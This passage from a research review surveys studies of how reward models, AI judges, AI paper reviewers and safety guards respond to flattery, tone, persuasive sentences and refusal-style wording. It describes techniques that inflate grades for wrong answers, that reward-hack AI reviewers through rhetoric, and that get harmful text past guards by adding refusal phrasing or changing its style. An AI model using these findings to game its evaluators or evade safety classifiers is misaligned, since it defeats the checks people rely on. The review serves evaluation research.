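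Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful information in these models. But part of the failure follows from how they defined the direction, which separates agreement from disagreement whether or not the user is right. Removing it should therefore reduce agreement with both true and false claims. A developer wants to remove only agreement with false claims, which requires the reward model to also represent whether a claim is true. The definition doesn't explain why the AllenAI model switched to wrong answers more often after the repair, so that result is better evidence that the bias is complex.

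Agreement may also be linked to other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that attempts to exploit a reward model through sycophancy and length produced nearly the same internal activity. A detector trained on one also recognized the other, and a policy optimized to exploit one also increased the other.

A newer method has had more success, at least by its own measure. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave the activations alone and change the weights that convert them into a reward:

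w′ = w − λ[(w · c)/(c · c)]c

Here w is the list of weights, c is the direction of an attribute such as sycophancy, and λ sets the strength of the edit. When λ is 1 and both methods use the same direction, this edit has exactly the same effect on the reward as Fein and colleagues' repair. The methods differ in how researchers find the direction, how strongly they edit along it and when they apply the edit. Liu and colleagues learn the directions partly from controlled rewrites, limit how much each edit may reduce accuracy, and choose which attributes to correct for each new dataset.

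They used an edited version of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to select answers from two small language models and to train those models. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, rated the answers less sycophantic than those produced with the original reward model, and similar in quality. This doesn't contradict the earlier failure, because the two studies used different reward models and tests. A lower sycophancy rating doesn't show whether the edited model still rewards agreement with users who are right.

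### Other weak points that affect tests of tone

Older results about tone may not apply to newer reward models, because the models can treat length differently. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the older OpenAssistant model preferred a correct mathematics answer to an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. The newer AllenAI model showed the opposite pattern, at 81.2% when the correct answer was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for long answers. A friendly rewrite that adds a few sentences could therefore score higher with the older model and lower with the newer one, even if neither responds to friendliness.

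Small changes in vocabulary cause a similar problem. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models, including some general chat models used for scoring, with ten kinds of change. Five were changes to the prompt, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five were changes to the responses, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating the text.

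The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the model's confidence in the better response of each pair before and after the change. They divided the average loss of confidence by its standard deviation to get an effect size. To check whether a loss could be due to chance, they randomly reversed the signs of the differences many times and counted how often this produced an equally strong result.

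They conclude that most reward models have their own pattern of weak points. In their table, 22 of the 26 models show a significant loss of confidence from at least one change on ordinary chat prompts, although their text gives 80.7%, which would be 21. Markdown formatting, for example, greatly reduced the confidence of SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (an effect size of 0.91) but increased that of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (−0.49). Two 27-billion-parameter Skywork models had no significant weak points on these prompts.

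However, some weaknesses were very common. Translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 models, and synonyms did so for 20. The results suggest that models have both individual quirks and shared weaknesses, though these two shared ones are unrelated to pleasantness. The models were more robust in objective domains, such as mathematics and code, than in chat and safety. That robustness apparently doesn't extend to users' stated opinions, since some of the highest rates of agreement with wrong users came from mathematics questions.

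The synonym result matters for tests of tone because making an answer cheerful also changes its words. If a neutral change of words can alter the reward too, an experimenter needs a control that changes the wording but not the tone, which a double rewrite partly provides.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether these weaknesses affect training. For each of ten reward models, they trained one policy on clean prompts and another with the same kinds of change mixed in. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore style, judged the answers.

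### Praise and the remaining gaps

None of these experiments measures how adding praise of the user to an otherwise unchanged answer affects the reward. The sycophancy tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues include flattery, but they mix it with agreement. Results about agreement can't replace a test of flattery, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two behaviours have separate internal directions in models that write text.

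General measures of sentiment may not fill this gap either. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that such measures could miss praise of the user's work, the most common kind in their tests. Unwarranted praise was common where there was no single right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in 41.9% of responses about moral questions but only 1.3% of those about economics, and GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on the moral questions. Reward models may have encouraged this during training, but so may examples written by people or other models. The study doesn't separate these causes.

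These tests also don't include praise of the evaluator. The closest example, "This famous response WINS!", praises the answer rather than the evaluator. A reward model trained on answers addressed to users may have seen very little praise of a grader, so there is no strong reason to expect such praise to raise or lower its scores much.

Tone has received more attention than politeness and apology. The 12-bias benchmark by Zhou and colleagues tests sentiment separately on recent reward models. *Reward Auditor* has no test for politeness or apology, and the agreement experiments did not vary them. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) includes users who prefer "warm, friendly responses", but it is designed to measure whether a reward model can adapt to a user's preferences. A model could pass by rewarding warmth only for users who want it, or fail by rewarding it for everyone.

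## Do AI judges score flattering answers higher?

Praising an AI judge raises the scores that some models give and lowers the scores that others give, but the average effect is very small. Judges usually rate a cheerful answer below a neutral one, though they penalise a sad or angry tone much more. Most of these results come from judges released in 2024 and 2025. The newest tests, from 2026, mainly cover AI reviewers of scientific papers, which favour confident writing over cautious writing.

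Judges also strongly prefer sycophantic answers in some experiments, but those answers usually mix praise with agreement.

### Praise of the judge

Mathematics is a good place to look for this bias because a compliment to the grader can't make a wrong solution more correct. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence that tried to persuade them.

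The researchers tried seven kinds of persuasion and wrote five versions of each. They give the most detail for Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. These four judges and six benchmarks make 24 cases for each kind of persuasion.

| Persuasion | What the added sentence does | Cases in which the score rose (of 24) | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair treatment in return for effort | 23 | 2.34% |
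| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | Claims that a logical model would naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | Claims that a mathematics expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise or insight | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | Claims that 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | Pleads hard circumstances or limited ability | 7 | 0.89% |

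Flattery was one of the weaker methods, and the last column overstates its effect because it excludes the cases in which the score fell. Across all 24 cases, the average rise was only about 0.35%, or roughly a hundredth of a point on the five-point scale, compared with 3.2% for appeals to consistency. If flattery had no effect and each case were a coin toss, scores would still rise in 16 or more of the 24 cases about 8% of the time.

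The effect of flattery also varied by judge. Flattery lowered GPT-4o's scores on five of the six benchmarks, by up to 2.2%, so the other three judges account for nearly all the rises. Across all 14 judges, the average effect ranged from a rise of about 3.8% for Llama 3.2 1B to a fall of about 3.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell on average for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and all three Llama models with 8 billion or more parameters, and rose for most of the Qwen models. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable to persuasion. That's fair for the seven methods taken together, but the results for flattery look more like differences between models than a shared weakness.

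It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from praise. One of the flattering sentences compliments the solution as well as the judge, by saying that the judge's "sharp analytical skills" will reveal the solution's logic. Some of the identity sentences also praise the judge as "reliable and precise", but they add that such a model should accept the solution. The identity sentences worked in more cases than the flattering ones. Perhaps a sentence has more influence when it tells the judge what to conclude, although the claim that 93% of people would rate the solution highly also does that and worked in fewer than half the cases.

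The experiment has no control in which the added sentence is neutral. The pity results show that adding a sentence doesn't automatically raise the score, but most of those sentences mention possible flaws in the solution, which gives the judge a reason to lower it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tested judges on answers to questions about images, shows why a control matters. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, an ordinary plausible explanation moved the judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. Much of the apparent effect of persuasion may therefore come from adding any text that supports the answer.

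The judges' high scores for wrong solutions were a bigger problem than flattery. Even without persuasive text, GPT-4o gave the wrong solutions about 3 points out of 5 on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them more than 4. A wrong solution could deserve some credit because the grading instructions also asked about clarity and completeness, but a judge that gives one 4 points has probably missed the error. A change of a hundredth of a point matters little by comparison.

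### Model size and warnings

Hwang and colleagues found that larger judges weren't reliably harder to persuade. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than the 8B version did, and GPT-4o in more cases than GPT-4o mini. They suggest that a more capable model may understand the persuasion better and so respond to it more.

These comparisons pool all seven methods. For flattery alone, the two judges with about 1 billion parameters were the most easily swayed, with scores rising by about 3.8% and 3.5% on average. The larger Qwen2.5 models showed no steady trend with size. Their average change was close to zero at 3 and 7 billion parameters and about 1% at 14 and 72 billion. A very small model therefore seems a poor choice of judge, but among larger models, size does little to predict how flattery will affect scores.

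Combining flattery with an appeal to consistency raised the scores Qwen2.5-14B gave to solutions by about 5.5% on average, compared with 1.1% for flattery alone and 2.4% for an appeal to consistency alone. Of the ten most effective pairs of methods, only this one included flattery.

The researchers also tried two changes to the judge's instructions, again with Qwen2.5-14B. Telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some methods, such as consistency, but did little against identity and reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make things worse, because the judge often worked the persuasive sentence into its justification. They ran this test only on the MATH benchmark, where flattery had raised this judge's scores by just 0.1%, so it provides almost no evidence on whether a warning protects against flattery.

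### Cheerful answers

The best-known test of tone comes from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as part of CALM, a framework for measuring 12 biases in AI judges. The test used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and six judges from 2024 compared the pair again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. It was about 99% when the judges repeated the comparison with neither answer changed.

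The table gives the average robustness rate of the six judges.

| Emotion added | To the better answer | To the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 72% | 92% |
| Sad | 36% | 94% |
| Angry | 36% | 95% |
| Fearful | 34% | 95% |

Making the better answer cheerful changed 28% of the verdicts, and making it sad, angry or fearful changed nearly two-thirds. The researchers report that accuracy typically fell when they added emotion to the better answer and tended to rise when they added it to the worse one, so the judges were favoring the less emotional answer.

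So the judges preferred neutral answers, then cheerful ones, with the negative emotions a long way behind. A study's result can therefore depend on which answers are compared. An experimenter who compared cheerful answers only with gloomy ones would conclude that these judges reward cheerfulness, while one who compared them only with neutral ones would conclude that the judges punish it. Many measures of sentiment run from negative to positive with neutral in the middle, and a straight line fitted to such a scale would not show that neutral answers scored highest.

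Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer and generally stronger judge, was more sensitive to tone than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest. When the better answer became cheerful, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 80% of its verdicts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 61%. When the better answer took on one of the other emotions, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept at least 64% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept about 26%.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the rewriting rather than the emotion. In the paper's example of a frustrated answer, a numerical comparison "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality", and a judge could reasonably mark that down as silly. Five human reviewers checked the rewrites and found few unintended biases, but there was no neutral rewrite to measure the effect of rewording alone. Rewording is less likely to explain the gap between cheerful and sad answers, because the same model produced both in the same way.

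It may be reasonable for a judge to consider tone. In one example, the question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet first chose a formal answer over a chatty one. When the formal answer was made angry and ended with "Get it right!", the judge switched to the chatty one. Its stated reason was that the confrontational tone might put some users off, and many people would agree. But the formal answer also wrongly says that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet (it comes before "lever"), and the judge called the explanation accurate both times.

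### Judges with detailed instructions

A later study, *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that AI judges mostly penalise this kind of decoration. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller models fine-tuned for judging. GPT-4o wrote 11 altered versions of each of 50 good answers. Each version introduced one possible source of bias, such as needless length, a fake reference or an emotional tone. The judges received a detailed rubric, reasoned step by step and scored each answer separately from 1 to 10.

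Almost all the altered answers scored lower on average than the clean ones. Extra length reduced GPT-4o's average score only from 9.12 to 8.78, whereas an irrelevant or incorrect reference reduced it to 3.94. GPT-5.1 correctly penalized answers containing a factual error, and its average score fell from 9.20 to 3.38. Gao and colleagues group sentiment with length and other stylistic features, and report that judges were less sensitive to these features than to obvious additions such as references. Their definition of sentiment includes politeness and agreeable phrasing, so the result can't be attributed to cheerfulness alone.

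The way they chose the answers made scores more likely to fall than rise. They started with answers that GPT-4o had already scored at 9 or 10, so a pleasant tone could hardly raise them. They also kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9, and otherwise asked for a revision. That rule is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.94 that the same model later gave to the answers with references. The selection may have used different instructions, but that would mean the scores depend heavily on the instructions.

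Gao and colleagues suggest that a rubric helps the judge disregard length, references and emotional tone, but their own comparison gives this mixed support. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on clean answers and another on altered ones, then had GPT-4o score what each copy wrote. With a one-line request for a score, the copy trained on clean answers led by about 0.4 points on all three test sets. With the rubric, GPT-4o scored more strictly throughout, and that copy's lead shrank to 0.24 on one set but grew to 0.81 and 1.17 on the others. The experiment doesn't show how much of these differences was due to tone.

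### Checkable answers and direct comparisons

Tone and flattery might matter less when the judge can work out whether an answer is right. Ye, Wang and colleagues found stronger biases on everyday preference data than on factual questions. They suggest that the two answers in a factual pair differ more in quality, so a bias is less likely to change the verdict. But they tested most biases on only one kind of data, so the difference may come from the biases rather than the questions. Sentiment, which they tested on factual questions, changed more verdicts than any bias they tested on preference data, once we subtract the changes that happen by chance.

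Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, found the opposite pattern. They used a language model to discover new biases, such as a preference for novelty, in seven small open judges, then rewrote wrong answers to exploit those biases. This raised the average error rate by 11.1 percentage points in mathematics but only by 5.5 to 6.8 points in coding, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They conclude that biases matter more on simple tasks.

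Another explanation is that the judges were already closer to guessing in the other subjects, so they had fewer correct verdicts to lose through bias. Their original error rate was about 32% in mathematics and about 48% in coding, where random guessing would give 50%. The effect probably depends on whether the judge itself can check the answer, not on whether someone could. The judges that gave wrong mathematics solutions 3 or 4 points out of 5 evidently hadn't checked them well, even though every solution was checkable.

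Such rewrites also fool stronger judges. Lai and colleagues built a harder test from answers that had fooled the model Qwen3-32B, and GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of the pairs. The best of the five judges they tried, Doubao-Seed-1.6, chose wrong in 20.4%. Their examples of biases don't include flattery.

How large a bias looks also depends on whether the judge scores one answer or compares two. Hwang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to compare pairs of solutions to 100 MATH problems and call a tie if neither was better. An appeal to consistency raised the win rate of the solution that contained it from 36% to 42%. In single scoring, the same appeal had raised this judge's MATH scores by only 1.6%. When two answers are nearly equal, a small bias is enough to decide between them, and most of the extra wins came from pairs that had been ties. Their table of comparisons leaves out flattery,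 but they write that six of the seven methods raised the win rate. The table shows five that did and one that didn't, so flattery must have raised it too, though the amount is unknown.

A comparison could also count against a decorated answer, because the decoration may seem out of place beside a plain one. This might help explain why emotion had such a strong effect on the judges in CALM. It can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues' judges penalised most of the altered answers without a plain one for comparison.

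### AI reviewers of scientific papers

The most thorough tests of current judges concern peer review, where their verdicts have real consequences. According to *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the AI conference AAAI 2026 planned to add one AI-written review to each submission's first round. The tests measure whether a paper scores higher when it presents the same science more favourably, which is the nearest thing to positive tone in academic writing. They don't cover compliments to the reviewer or a cheerful tone.

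*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another AI conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in opposite directions, for example making its novelty claims more assertive or more cautious, with instructions to keep the methods, results and meaning the same. Five reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated every version on a 10-point scale.

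Assertive claims of novelty raised the rating by an average of 0.19 points, and cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Emphasising the paper's advantages over other methods raised it by 0.29, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. More sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. But under the standard instructions, one reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, lowered its ratings on average even for GPT-5.5's favourable rewrites.

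Papers with low first ratings tended to score higher after rewriting, and those with high first ratings tended to score lower. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, since a paper that got an unusually low rating by chance will usually score higher the next time, even without rewriting. Comparing the assertive and cautious versions avoids this problem because both started from the same original. Between those versions, the way a paper presented its evidence changed its chance of an acceptable rating (6 or above) by 13 percentage points.

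Other studies also found that AI reviewers penalise caution. Wang and colleagues saw this in two AI referees tested on papers from the previous year's ICLR. The largest study, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), covered 504 papers and six reviewers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six consistently favoured confident rewrites of the papers over cautious ones. The researchers describe this as a reward for confident rhetoric, but the cautious rewrites changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident ones did. The originals contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. Much of the difference could therefore be a penalty for heavy hedging. Fein and colleagues found a similar bias against hedged answers in reward models.

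A penalty for hedging can be justified, because a paper that says its method "may" work claims less than one that says it works. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to rule this out with an automatic measure of factual consistency, where 1 is a perfect match with the original. The cautious versions scored 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds of rewrite, and 0.935 after the researchers removed the hedging and boosting expressions. Their content was therefore mostly, but perhaps not entirely, the same as the original's.

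Authors can also praise their own work in a paper. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that edits to presentation alone raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points, while a reviewer's scores for the same paper normally vary by only 0.10 to 0.28 points. The reviewers repeated the papers' descriptions of their own strengths instead of assessing the content independently, which the researchers call "review parroting". The praise is for the work rather than the reader, so it isn't flattery, but it gives authors an easy way to put favourable words into a review.

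However, it is hard to rewrite a whole paper without changing its content. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI rewrites of 60 papers raised their scores by 0.45 on average, but the rewriting models also invented interpretations that the experiments didn't support. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude reviewers did. The researchers connect this with models' known tendency to prefer their own writing, which is unrelated to how positive the writing is.

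Stricter instructions lowered ratings but didn't consistently reduce the effect of the rewrites. In a second prompt, Li and colleagues told the reviewers to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating fell by 1.36 points, but the rating gap between rewrites that played up the evidence and those that played it down grew from about 0.46 points to 0.72.

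## Do safety guards pass text because it sounds pleasant?

A pleasant tone probably doesn't get text past safety guards in most cases, though researchers have hardly tested this directly. Most of the evidence concerns safety judges rather than guards. No published experiment appears to have added cheerfulness or praise to harmful text and measured how often a deployed guard let it through. The nearest tests on guards used polite requests, replies that compliment the user while agreeing, and solemn remarks about ethics. Politeness and compliments had no consistent effect.

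Wording that sounds like a refusal affects some safety judges and guards much more than pleasant wording does. Pleasantness seems to matter more when judges assess whether a chatbot treats a vulnerable person well, because some appear to score warmth as if it were good care.

### An apology and a friendly offer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested refusal wording and friendly wording on the same 11 judges, which were models from five families, all from late 2023 or 2024. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse, toxicity, sexually explicit material and self-harm. The researchers collected 2,303 pairs of answers from various models, and three people compared each pair for safety and quality.

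The researchers then made five changes that should not affect safety. They started an answer with an apologetic refusal, added a fake source, or ended it with a friendly offer of further help. They also had a model reword answers to make them longer, and swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

In one test, judges compared each answer with an altered copy of itself, so they should have called a tie. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the altered copy minus the percentage for the original. In a more realistic test, judges compared answers from two models after all of one model's answers had been altered. This test measured how far that model's win rate moved. The table gives the range across the 11 judges, with the median in brackets.

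| Change | Near-identical answers | Answers from different models |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic refusal added | −49 to +97 (+48) | −8 to +15 (+6) |
| Friendly offer added | −17 to +10 (0) | −1 to +2 (0) |
| Fake source added | −48 to +2 (−7) | −8 to 0 (−5) |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 (−5) | −2 to 0 (−1) |
| Order swapped (positive favours the first answer) | −36 to +64 (0) | −29 to +18 (−4) |

When the answers were nearly identical, nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic refusal by at least 39 points. GPT-4 Turbo favoured it by 97 points, while Command R disfavoured it by 49. The friendly offer, which is the closest of the five changes to positive tone, had no consistent effect. Four judges favoured it, four disfavoured it and three were neutral.

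Some judges favoured the apologetic refusal but disfavoured the friendly offer. GPT-4 Turbo, which had the strongest preference for the refusal, disfavoured the offer by 14 points. Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the refusal by 46 points and disfavoured the offer by 17. If these judges simply favoured pleasant text, they should have favoured the offer too.

The results fit better with the view that evaluators learn separate shortcuts, in this case a link between refusal wording and safety. Friendly offers often follow refusals, but chatbots also end ordinary answers with them, so they should be a weaker sign of safety.

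The added sentence both apologised and declined to answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apologising from that of appearing to refuse. The explanation also doesn't account for why Command R counted the sentence against an answer.

The effects were smaller in the realistic test, presumably because there were real differences between the answers. An apologetic refusal still raised a model's win rate by 10 points or more with five of the 11 judges, which could easily change which of two models looks safer. The friendly offer never moved the win rate by more than 2 points, less than the 3.1% to 5.7% variation Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in three of the judges when repeating the same run.

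Judges that agreed with the human majority more often were not reliably less affected by these changes. Agreement ranged from 62% to 71% and was higher for the larger model in each family than for the smaller one.

### Juries and shared errors

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, panels of judges that decide by majority vote. One jury contained the larger model from each family and another the smaller ones. For a third, they picked Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with people. Claude and Llama also had opposite biases about answer order, which the researchers hoped would cancel out.

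The hand-picked jury was the least affected by the five changes, though it was still sensitive to apologies and to the order of the answers. All three juries agreed with people about as well as the best single judges did.

Voting can cancel out opposite biases, but not a bias that most of the jury's members share. Two of the three members favoured the apologetic refusal by 46 and 66 points, so they could outvote Command R Plus, which was nearly neutral. The researchers also appear to have chosen the jury's members using the same data they tested it on, so it might do worse on new data.

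*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges often make the same mistakes. The study compared the verdicts of four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from the HarmBench project, with human labels for 6,642 answers. Four chatbots had given these answers to harmful requests, most of them under attacks designed to make the chatbots comply. When three of the judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too, with accuracy as low as 17%, compared with a little over 50% overall.

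The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The study therefore mainly measures false alarms on difficult texts, and the overall figure that gives the paper its title doesn't mean that these judges are guessing on ordinary text. The study gives a good reason not to treat agreement among judges as proof, but it doesn't show that they share a weakness for pleasant wording.

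### Polite requests and complimentary replies

The best test of how politeness affects guards comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, October 2026). The researchers tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email, and block it if it looks unsafe. They reworded 58 user requests in several ways, including a polite and wordy style, and left the agent's actions unchanged. The guards judged 1,220 actions, 352 of them unsafe. As a control, the researchers also changed only the spacing in the requests, to measure how often verdicts changed when the wording stayed the same.

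Polite wording didn't significantly reduce the share of unsafe actions that any guard caught. It did change the rate of false alarms for three guards, lowering it by 4.8 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and 2.8 for TS-Guard, and raising it by 3.0 for Qwen 3.5 9B. The researchers warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow for an experiment with only 58 requests, so even these changes are uncertain.

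Translating the requests into other languages had larger effects than rewording them in English. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts however the researchers worded the request. Apart from rare random changes, its verdicts also stayed the same when they removed the request, so it was evidently judging from the rest of the record.

This is reassuring about polite users, but it doesn't settle whether guards pass text because it sounds pleasant. The polite requests were also longer, and politeness isn't the same as cheerfulness or praise. The politeness was in the user's request while the harm was in the agent's action, so the guards never judged harmful text that was pleasantly worded.

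A small experiment in *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) comes closer to testing flattery. The researchers wrote 16 variations of a reply telling the user that they were right, some of which also complimented the user. Llama Guard 3 8B then scored each variation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) as a reply to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. The researchers kept only the prompts for which the guard had rated the original reply safe.

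The original reply averaged 0.968, and the variations averaged between 0.917 and 0.982. An effusive compliment, "That's a chef's kiss of a statement—well done!", scored highest. But the lukewarm "You're not wrong, at all" scored 0.971, above the more flattering "You've expressed that perfectly, and I'm completely on board" at 0.959. These scores do not clearly show that praise makes a reply look safer.

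The scores started so high that praise could raise them only slightly. Every reply also agreed with the user, and whether agreement is harmful depends on what the user said. For some prompts, a different wording changed the score by as much as 0.93, a large change that the averages don't show. The guard was sensitive to phrasing, but it didn't consistently give the more complimentary phrasing a higher score.

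### Other changes of tone and style

In September 2026, Yongxi Zhou, Wenbo Ye and colleagues tested the effect of tone more carefully in *Style Over Substance* (unrelated to the similarly titled study of AI reviewers), though the tone they tested was solemn rather than cheerful. They added fixed passages before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. Some passages affected only the tone, for example by moralising or expressing ethical concern. Others also made a new claim, such as that the reply was a refusal. Eight judges, including two guards, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, assessed the results.

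The passages that affected only tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and 0.6% or less of each other language model's. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 judged the same text several times, their verdicts varied in no more than 0.5% of cases, so some of the effect is probably real. However, no single tone-only passage produced a statistically significant shift towards "safe" after correction for the number of tests.

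Passages that made a new claim had about three times as much effect on both models. The largest effect came from refusal wording, which reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The worst passage for Llama Guard 4 reversed 12.3%. No passage reversed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is within its normal variation. Some passages made judges stricter. With one moralising addition, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies it had previously missed and missed no new ones.

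The instructions also mattered. A shorter prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content cut the 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had also told it to judge content instead of tone, so such an instruction doesn't always work. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, where the 13 judges they tested rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what the judges already treated as safe.

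Safety classifiers may resist added passages better than small prompted judges do. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) added several passages to harmful texts that each judge had correctly identified. At least one passage reversed the verdict on 3.4% of the texts for the HarmBench classifier, and on 57% to 100% for three small prompted language models, though the 100% figure comes from only 16 texts. The difference doesn't hold for every guard and judge, since the worst passage for Llama Guard 4 affected it far more than any passage affected Claude Haiku 4.5.

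The HarmBench classifier did much worse when the harmful text itself changed style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as a list, a news report or a story. People relabelled the new versions and almost always agreed with the original labels. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each classifier missed before rewriting and after rewriting in the style that caused the largest rise for the group.

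| Classifier | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% |

The test had only 50 harmful answers, so the rise of 24 percentage points for HarmBench amounts to 12 more misses, and the rise for WildGuard to five. The three classifiers that missed more harmful answers also raised fewer false alarms, so the new style seems to have made them more lenient overall. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. The list style slightly improved the accuracy of all four.

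None of these styles is cheerful or flattering, so the experiment shows only that a change of style can mislead a guard.

Judges also disagree about what "safe" means, which can matter more than style. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess the safety of answers to requests, including requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice in regulated fields unsafe because a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. The judges were more consistent about violence and other obvious harms. The researchers also reworded the advice in ten ways, some more formal and some more conversational, and found some inconsistency in the judgments. They measured this across all ten versions together, so the results don't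 show whether a conversational tone made advice look safer.

### Warmth mistaken for good care

The evidence for a bias towards pleasant text is stronger when the judge assesses emotional support. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The judges scored qualities such as empathy and crisis handling from 0 to 5. A psychologist also scored a sample of the messages, 173 of which were usable for comparison.

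The judges' instructions capped empathy scores at 3 for replies whose warmth was only for show. But in their largest disagreements with the psychologist, the judges gave 4 or 5 to warm but hollow replies that the psychologist had scored 1 or 2. In one conversation, a user was at immediate risk of self-harm, and the chatbot responded warmly but did not direct the user to sources of help or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave the reply full marks for both empathy and crisis handling.

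In Keeman and Keeman's study, Gemini's average empathy score was 0.59 points above the psychologist's and GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.28 above, but Claude's was 0.25 below. They conclude that all three judges reward hollow warmth as empathy, and they suggest that training on human approval is the cause. The averages support a weaker conclusion, because Claude didn't overrate empathy overall, though particular replies may still have misled it.

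Of the three judges, only Gemini was more lenient than the psychologist on crisis handling. It scored 1.89 points higher, though on only about 11 messages. The other two were slightly stricter than the psychologist on crises, and clearly stricter on the safety of advice and on whether the chatbot encouraged dependence. Averaging the three judges' scores carried some of Gemini's leniency into the final score.

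The study can't show that warmth caused the high scores, because the researchers didn't compare warm and neutral versions of the same message. Gemini also rated replies from its own model family 0.99 points higher than the other judges did, so part of its leniency may be a preference for its own style. The comparison depends on one psychologist, who helped design the test. Even so, judges could plausibly make this mistake more often here than when looking for dangerous instructions, because real empathy and hollow reassurance use many of the same words.

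### Hostile words and politely worded abuse

Researchers had similar worries about classifiers for toxic language before chatbots were common. A classifier that relies on hostile words could flag harmless sentences that contain them and miss abuse that doesn't. Pinneri and Louizos cite HateCheck, a 2021 set of tests for hate-speech detectors, as evidence that safety classifiers often rely on such surface cues. They add that negation and simple rewording frequently caused errors.

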